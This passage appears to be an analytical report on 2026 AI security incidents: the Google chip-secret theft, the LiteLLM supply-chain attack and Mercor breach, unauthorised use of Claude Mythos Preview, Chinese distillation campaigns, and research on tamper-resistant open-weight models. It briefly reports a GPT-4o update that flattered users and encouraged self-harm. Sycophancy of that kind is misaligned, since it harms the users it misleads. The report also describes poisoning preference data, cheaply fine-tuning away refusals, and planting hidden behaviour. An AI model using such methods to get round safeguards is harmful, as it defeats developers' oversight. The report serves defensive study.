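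Google's records contained the evidence of the theft, but nobody had examined them closely enough. Investigators found Ding's older uploads only three weeks after catching him with a new one. Logging helps only if somebody has a reason to look, and Ding's appearance at the conference gave Google that reason.

### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. For the espionage charges, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. They relied partly on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

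Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence on this point insufficient and threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000.

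The United States has continued to treat the case as a foreign policy matter. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was by then appealing his conviction.

The theft may have done little direct harm. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China, and his lawyers described the files as personal notes. At sentencing, the lawyers cited the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product, MLex reported. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

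That description is not very reassuring about Google's defences. If a disorganised thief could copy files for almost a year without being stopped, a trained agent in the same job probably could have too, and would have avoided appearing at a public conference.

### How the attack on LiteLLM reached Mercor

The Mercor breach began with LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The security firm Snyk estimates that LiteLLM is typically downloaded millions of times a day (Nolan 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

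The attackers appear to have reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program LiteLLM used to scan its code for security flaws. LiteLLM's automated system was not set to use a specific version of Trivy, so it could fetch a new one that nobody had checked. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer say they think a compromised copy of Trivy then let the attackers read the passwords for publishing new releases (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). By their account, Trivy ran in the same environment as the publishing tools, and the passwords were stored there.

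On 24 March 2026 they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched a victim's computer for passwords and access keys, including those for databases and cloud accounts. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

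PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. Its account, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), describes hundreds of bots flooding a public discussion of the problem, which made it harder for users to find out what was going on.

Forty minutes was enough to do a great deal of damage because many companies' systems install new versions automatically. Some of them had never chosen LiteLLM and had it only because another program needed it. Companies whose systems were set to stay on an older version were safe. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected organisations at more than 2,500.

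### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce data that makes AI models more capable. On 31 March 2026, it confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. It told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, had acted quickly to contain the incident and had outside specialists investigating. It did not answer her questions about claims by the extortion gang Lapsus$.

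Most of the alarming details come from those claims. Lapsus$ said it had obtained as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* gives a lower figure of hundreds of gigabytes, which also came from the gang. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. An extortion gang has reason to exaggerate, but the samples make it unlikely that Lapsus$ was bluffing entirely.

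It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Security researchers have linked the malicious LiteLLM code to another group, TeamPCP. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believe the two groups had recently begun to collaborate, which would explain how Lapsus$ got credentials that TeamPCP had stolen.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach led to a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people.

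### Why a supplier of training data is a valuable target

Suppliers such as Mercor provide data for post-training, which shapes how a model behaves. Someone who reads this data can learn what a developer is trying to teach its next model and how the developer judges success. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the attackers had obtained some customers' datasets and information about those customers' secret projects. A competitor with that information could avoid paying for some of the same work.

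An intruder who can change the data could do more harm. Suppose an expert compares two pieces of computer code and marks the safer one as better. If an intruder reverses the mark, the developer will train its model to prefer the less safe code. One reversed mark would make little difference, but an intruder might alter many examples that share some feature. Experiments on data poisoning have succeeded with as few as 250 documents. The developer might also check this data less carefully than text from the public web, because it paid experts to produce it.

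The public accounts of the Mercor breach describe stolen data and report no tampering, but they do not rule it out. The malicious version of LiteLLM collected database passwords, and a password that lets someone read a database often lets them edit it too. To be confident that nobody changed the data, Mercor or its customers would need to compare it with copies made before the attack. Reading through it would be less reliable, because an expert's opinion can look odd without being false.

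Contractors' personal details from the breach could also help an attacker choose whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. A group of unauthorised users reportedly began using the model the same day. They relied on a contractor's access and on naming patterns learned from the Mercor leak.

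A naming pattern is mainly useful to someone who already has a working login, because software usually requests a model by name. If the system checks that the login is valid but not whether its owner may use that model, guessing the name correctly is enough to get access. The reported account suggests that something like this happened, and that Anthropic's restrictions depended partly on outsiders not knowing the model's name.

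Using a model through someone else's access is much less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can still monitor what the users do and shut them out once it discovers them. But Anthropic had restricted this model to keep the wrong people from using it. Defences against weight theft, which are central to RAND's security levels, do not stop people from using a model through someone else's access.

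The case also shows how one breach can make another easier. The first reported unauthorised use of Mythos came only two weeks after the attack on LiteLLM. A company reviewing the Mercor leak for passwords and personal data might reasonably have ignored model names.

### What the intruders had in common

| | Google | Mercor | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got in | An employee with his own company in China | Criminals; Lapsus$ claimed the data | A group of unauthorised users |
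| Route | Access that came with his job | Malicious versions of LiteLLM | A contractor's access and leaked naming patterns |
| Timing | 19 months from the first upload to its discovery | Malicious versions online for 40 minutes; Mercor confirmed the breach a week later | Use reportedly began on the day of the announcement |
| What was lost | Over 2,000 pages of chip and data-centre designs | Up to four terabytes of data, according to Lapsus$ | Control over who could use the model |

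Stronger defenses against outside intruders would have made little difference in these three cases, because each involved trusted access. Ding was allowed to read the files he copied. Victims of the LiteLLM attack installed the malicious code from the software's usual source, and the users of Mythos had a contractor's access.

Limiting what each trusted person or program could do would have helped more. LiteLLM has since begun to separate its security scans from its publishing system and to replace permanent passwords with temporary ones. It also plans to wait before installing new versions of other people's software. PyPI blocked the malicious versions within the hour, so waiting even a day would have protected LiteLLM's own users. But urgent security fixes would also arrive a day late.

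Such limits are harder to apply to someone like Ding. Google had already restricted the most sensitive designs to employees who needed them for their work, and he was one of them. A company can require a second person's approval before anyone copies model weights, because few people need to copy them, but requiring approval every time an engineer opens a design document would stop much of the work.

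### Why known breaches say little about unknown ones

The public tends to learn about breaches when the people responsible are careless or want attention. Ding spoke at an investor conference as the head of a competing company. Lapsus$ advertised the data it stole because extortion works only if the victim knows about the theft. A spy who steals from an AI company wants nobody to find out, and a company that discovers the theft may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Amateurs and criminals therefore probably account for a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks.

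Outsiders have few ways to correct for this. They lack access to classified information, so they depend on what former officials and national security experts, such as those at RAND, choose to disclose. Some former officials discussed spies and AI labs before the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026.

For the same reason, the lack of a publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights is only weak evidence that none has occurred. If criminals stole the weights and sold them widely, people would probably notice. But a state could run a stolen model inside an intelligence agency for years without outsiders noticing.

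## Distillation: copying American models through their public interfaces

Distillation lets a company copy much of what a model can do without stealing its weights or breaking into any systems. The company trains its own model, the student, on answers from a stronger one, the teacher. In 2026 American companies and security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a very large scale. Distillation matters for alignment because the copies may lack the original's safeguards, and because a leading developer may feel it has less time to spend on safety when its rivals catch up.

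### How distillation works

The copier first chooses a skill, such as writing code, and collects questions that call for it. It sends them to the teacher model through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, and saves the replies. It then discards the bad replies and trains the student model on the rest, so that the student gives a higher probability to each word the teacher used. With enough examples, the student starts to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

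AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A team pays for each answer only once and can train on it as often as it likes.

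When Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015, the student model learned from the probability the teacher model gave to every possible output, including when two words were almost equally likely. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that a copier working through an API gets only the outputs. The copier can partly make up for this by asking the teacher to write out its reasoning, so that the student learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The copier can also use the teacher as a reward model to grade the student's attempts.

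Distillation is neither unusual nor, in itself, illegal. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, pointed out that Google distils its own large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, and a rival that does so anyway is breaking a contract.

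### What a student learns

Distillation works best on a narrow skill that the copier can test. In 2025 DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 got 97.3%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) got 94.3%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, got 83.9%. The gaps were wider on the harder AIME problems, where R1 got 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter model got 72.6%, and the smallest got 28.9%.

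Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that need broad knowledge, and their developers may have tuned them to do well on particular tests. Distillation is limited more fundamentally because leading models now learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. A teacher's answers can give the student a good start, but the copier still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the computing power. Toner therefore told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model.

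### Whether the safeguards survive

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models copied without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic offered no test of this, but there is reason to expect it. A model shows its safeguards mainly by refusing harmful requests, and someone copying its coding ability asks it for code. The copy is therefore trained on many helpful answers and very few refusals.

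Tests of finished models are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. However, DeepSeek may have put less work into safeguards, which would produce the same gap with or without distillation.

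In controlled experiments, *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled only harmless tasks into student models that already refused harmful requests. The students got better at following instructions but also became more willing to help with harmful requests, so distillation can weaken a student's own safeguards. The effect could be larger or smaller in a full-scale copy, because the experiments trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model and used automated judges to score the answers. Distillation can also fail to pass on the teacher's safeguards. *DART* (2026), a study of how models handle questions about demographic groups, found that its student learned to reason but did not pick up the teacher's unstated limits on harmful output.

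*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found more mixed results. On harmless prompts, distilled models gave stereotyped answers about twice as often as ordinary instruction-trained models (10.5% against 4.9%). They also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, which the ordinary models almost never did. But they protected private information better, leaking it 50% of the time under one attack, compared with 97% for the ordinary models.

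A student model can also inherit its teacher's faults. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers gave teacher models unsafe habits and then filtered the training data they produced. In one setting, the unsafe behaviour was still 34 percentage points more common in the students, though results varied a lot between training runs. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a related effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), but mostly when teacher and student started from the same base model. A Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers is therefore less likely to pick up Claude's hidden traits, good or bad.

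Developers who copy a model can add their own safeguards, so the copy's safety depends largely on whether they want to. Some have other priorities. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that military researchers in China trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The report, by Reuters, is based on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents.

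### Anthropic's account of the campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said all three were trying to copy Claude's reasoning, coding or use of software tools. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

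Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The companies got access through resellers, which spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

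Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company "with high confidence", using network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and has long supported limits on chip sales to China. But in the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs.

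### The September advisory and China's reply

The US government took up the accusation in April, when White House official Michael Kratsios warned of industrial-scale copying. He said the copying could strip out protections meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

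The agencies described a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations", and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also disputed DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it left out the cost of data taken from American models.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not release those models until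 August and September 2025. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the advisory's account of which model trained which, but it does not undermine the general accusation, which several companies had made independently.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

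In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. They told American officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not address the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of use.

### How much of the gap did copying close?

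A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Most independent analysts are closer to the second view. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has built training datasets of this kind, estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that copying matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. He also thinks Claude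 Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Moonshot's Kimi K3, which contradicts the advisory. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much.

Epoch AI roughly estimated that distillation could let a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, so on this estimate copying would narrow the gap but not close it. The estimate rests on a handful of benchmarks, and US officials may have unpublished evidence. But most of the public accusations count exchanges, which show how hard a company tried to copy a model but are little evidence of how much it gained.

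### Defences and their limits

Developers can check who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that copiers exploited most. Resellers weaken this defence because the person who passes the check may not be the one who uses the account.

A developer can also look for patterns across requests and accounts. A single request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing what customers pay with how much they use. Copiers respond by spreading their requests across companies and cloud services, so that each sees only part of the pattern. Developers can counter this by sharing information, though that means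 cooperating with competitors.

Hiding a model's reasoning denies copiers some of the most useful training data. OpenAI did this from the start with its reasoning models, and Google later did the same with Gemini. DeepSeek partly got around this by asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Hidden reasoning can also leak through software flaws. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a flaw in OpenAI's system for condensing long conversations let researchers move reasoning from one model to another.

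The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers without telling them. These might contain less reasoning or reach the right result by a different route. A copier who was warned would just switch accounts. But a developer that suspects the wrong customer would be selling worse answers to an honest business that has no way of knowing. Toner raised a similar worry, that strict defences in general can get in the way of ordinary customers.

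Some researchers propose watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's answers that would show up in a student model trained on them. These could help a developer prove that its model was copied, but *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that they do not prevent the copying. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that defences in machine learning have often worked against a fixed attacker and then failed against one who adapted. Lambert thinks fully blocking distillation is close to impossible for any company that sells access through an API.

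### Why a smaller lead might mean less safety

A developer that is well ahead can delay a release to test a model or fix a problem without losing its lead. If copying helps a rival get close behind, the same delay could let the rival overtake it. Copying could therefore make the leader's own model less safe, even if the copy itself does no harm.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave this argument a mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (perfectly safe). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

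A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. The paper calls *e* enmity. It ranges from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. In the published equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety is

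*s* = Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

The formula comes from comparing the follower's two options. To beat a leader with safety *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

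Here is an example with invented numbers. Enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.4. The follower then distils the leader's model and raises its own capability to 0.6, which halves the lead.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Lead (Δ) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leader's safety (Δ/*e*) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 60% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.8 | 0.4 |
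| Follower's expected payoff | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The chance of disaster triples, although the leader still wins and its capability has not changed. The follower is also worse off, because it still loses the race and the risk is higher. In this model, copying makes sense for the follower only if it expects to overtake the leader. Real companies have other reasons to copy, such as wanting a better product to sell this year.

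Copying could also bring new teams into the race. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium safety level with *n* teams is μ/(*ne*), again capped at 1. Going from two teams to three then cuts safety by up to a third. This case, in which no team knows any capabilities, is the safest the paper considers, since a team that knows it is narrowly ahead or behind has more reason to take risks.

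### What the argument depends on

The result is very sensitive to enmity. If *e* were 0.2 in the example, the leader would choose perfect safety both before and after the copying. High enmity makes sense if the winner can dominate everyone else, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning would bring that much power. If it would not, losing matters less, and a smaller lead does less damage.

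The model also assumes that each gain in safety slows development by the same amount. But some safety work makes an AI system more useful, since customers want it to do what they ask. And if researchers need advanced systems to learn how to align them, a leader that slows down early may gain little safety from the extra time, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out as an argument in favour of racing.

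In the simple version of the model, only the nearest rival matters. This is a serious problem for the claim that Chinese copying makes American developers less careful. If OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to each other than either is to any Chinese company, a Chinese company could halve its distance from the leader without changing the leader's choice. The claim could still hold if enmity is much higher between countries than between companies, because a distant but hostile rival may be more willing to gamble than a close and friendly one. The published model, however, gives every team the same enmity.

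Finally, the teams in the model choose once and cannot negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states can influence whether their opponents race, through cooperation and perhaps through deterrence, such as threatening to sabotage a rival's project. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

A leader can also keep its best AI system for its own use or sell it only to selected customers, an option the model leaves out. Copiers would then have only older systems to learn from. Restricting access this way would protect the company's lead better than any of the technical defences, but it would give up some of the revenue that pays for the next system.

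## The Deep Ignorance experiment: building a model that resists retraining

Someone who has a model's weights, whether stolen or published, can retrain the model itself, while distillation produces only an imitation. A little retraining is usually enough to stop a model refusing harmful requests. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested a different kind of protection. They kept a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model would have no knowledge of it for an attacker to recover.

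### Why ordinary safeguards come off

Refusal training, which is part of post-training, changes what the model says but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo a shallow change in behaviour. Developers also run separate software that blocks harmful requests and answers, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch it off.

Removing a model's refusals has been cheap for years. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues did it to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing power, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Newer and much more capable models are not much harder to alter. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers who fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for a safety evaluation in April 2026 spent less than $500 on computing power.

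Tamper resistance is the amount of work an attacker has to do to undo a safeguard by changing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so a defender can only hope to make undoing it too much work. Many defences use unlearning, which tries to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. Their designers often report that these defences withstand hostile training on thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests even the best fail after several hundred training steps. Each step is one adjustment of the model's weights.

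### How the researchers removed the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology relevant to weapons. The first stage searched every training document for these terms and accepted any with fewer than two, which cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small classifier then sorted the rest into documents to keep and documents to discard. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

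The researchers then trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the total, without using the classifier. The "weak filter" model differed only in the last part of training, when they used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents.

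For comparison, the researchers also protected models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. A second version added training against simulated attacks.

Deep Ignorance tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

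### What the filtered models withstood

Before any attack, the filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Circuit breaking was slightly better than filtering at suppressing correct answers on the multiple-choice version.

The difference appeared under hostile fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained the models on the biology documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much training as the models protected only by unlearning. The contrast was even clearer with harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. Companies often fine-tune open models on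 their own documents, so they could remove a fragile safeguard without meaning to.

The University of Oxford, which also took part in the research, quotes Casper in an announcement as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, acknowledging that someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more. The hostile training used less than 0.1% as much text as the models' original training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips.

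The researchers think an attacker would struggle most to get good data. The WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. That might stop a small group without expertise, but a state with its own biologists could write the material itself.

Filtering also failed when the missing knowledge was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage gains little from the model, because they could read the passage themselves. This argument is less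 convincing for a long project, in which a model might explain and connect many sources. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field is worse at using material it looks up.

### Why filtering would not protect a model's loyalties

Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, but their models were not consistently harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because it consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime does not depend on rare facts. This hypothesis fits the results so far.

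If they are right, filtering would do little to stop a thief from changing whose interests a model serves. Any useful model has already learned what it means to favour one company or conceal a motive, because ordinary writing is full of examples of both. A developer could not remove those ideas without ruining the model, and the thief could write the retraining examples without special expertise.

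Filtering is also difficult where harmful and useful skills overlap. A model that knows nothing about breaking into computers would be poor at defending them.

### Whether the result holds for larger models

The evidence on larger models is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest model filtered this way was as weak at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When whole documents were removed, the factor was about 30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, about a quarter of the size of the Deep Ignorance models.

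Casper and colleagues cite a less encouraging test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, a much larger open model from OpenAI. Its bigger version has about 120 billion parameters. Developers publish few details of their filters, so it is hard to tell whether filtering failed because of the model's size or because of the filter itself. Size could matter because larger models tend to learn more from each example, and might pick up a subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

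### Stronger defences and attempts to break them

Researchers proposed better defences in 2026, and others broke many of them. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defences against hostile fine-tuning and tested six on four open models, training for longer than the usual tests do. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On Llama 3.1, at the fastest training speed, all six defended models ended up almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. One defence kept harmfulness low on Zephyr, but the defended Zephyr was much less capable than the undefended version even before the attack.

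Some attacks need no retraining. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked two well-known defences and raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Such results are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is a common test meant to fix this, and its developers ran it on 21 open models with nine attacks.

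Defences applied during pre-training have done better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, started from filtered data and added a second measure. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered one. These are the results for their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters:

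| Defence | Medical text needed (tokens) | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, with little loss of general ability. But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data, and an attacker could train on that many very quickly. The numbers also can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answers questions correctly.

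Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenged Deep Ignorance in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Versions of a model with different weights can give identical answers, yet some learn faster than others. After 293 training steps, a faster-learning version of the strong-filter model scored 69.3% on the questions it was trained on, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. The original version of the filtered model had reached 58.5%. Rosati and colleagues concluded that the apparent resistance was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written.

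The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A model can memorise the answers to questions it practises, and on new questions the filtered model scored 54% against 60% for the unfiltered one. The gap is small for an experiment with three runs of each model, but 293 steps is also a very short test compared with the 10,000 in Deep Ignorance. Rosati and colleagues showed that slow relearning by one version of a model is poor evidence that the model will resist a determined attacker. They did not show that an attacker can quickly restore everything the filter removed, and they accept that filtering can still be useful.

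### The dispute over publishing weights

A developer that publishes its weights must assume that someone will remove the safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw the larger gpt-oss model, which people download more than 3 million times a month. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) raises the same problem for terrorism. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open image models have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

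Open models also often pass through several companies, which may adapt or republish them, and any of these companies could add hidden behaviour before the model reaches the user.

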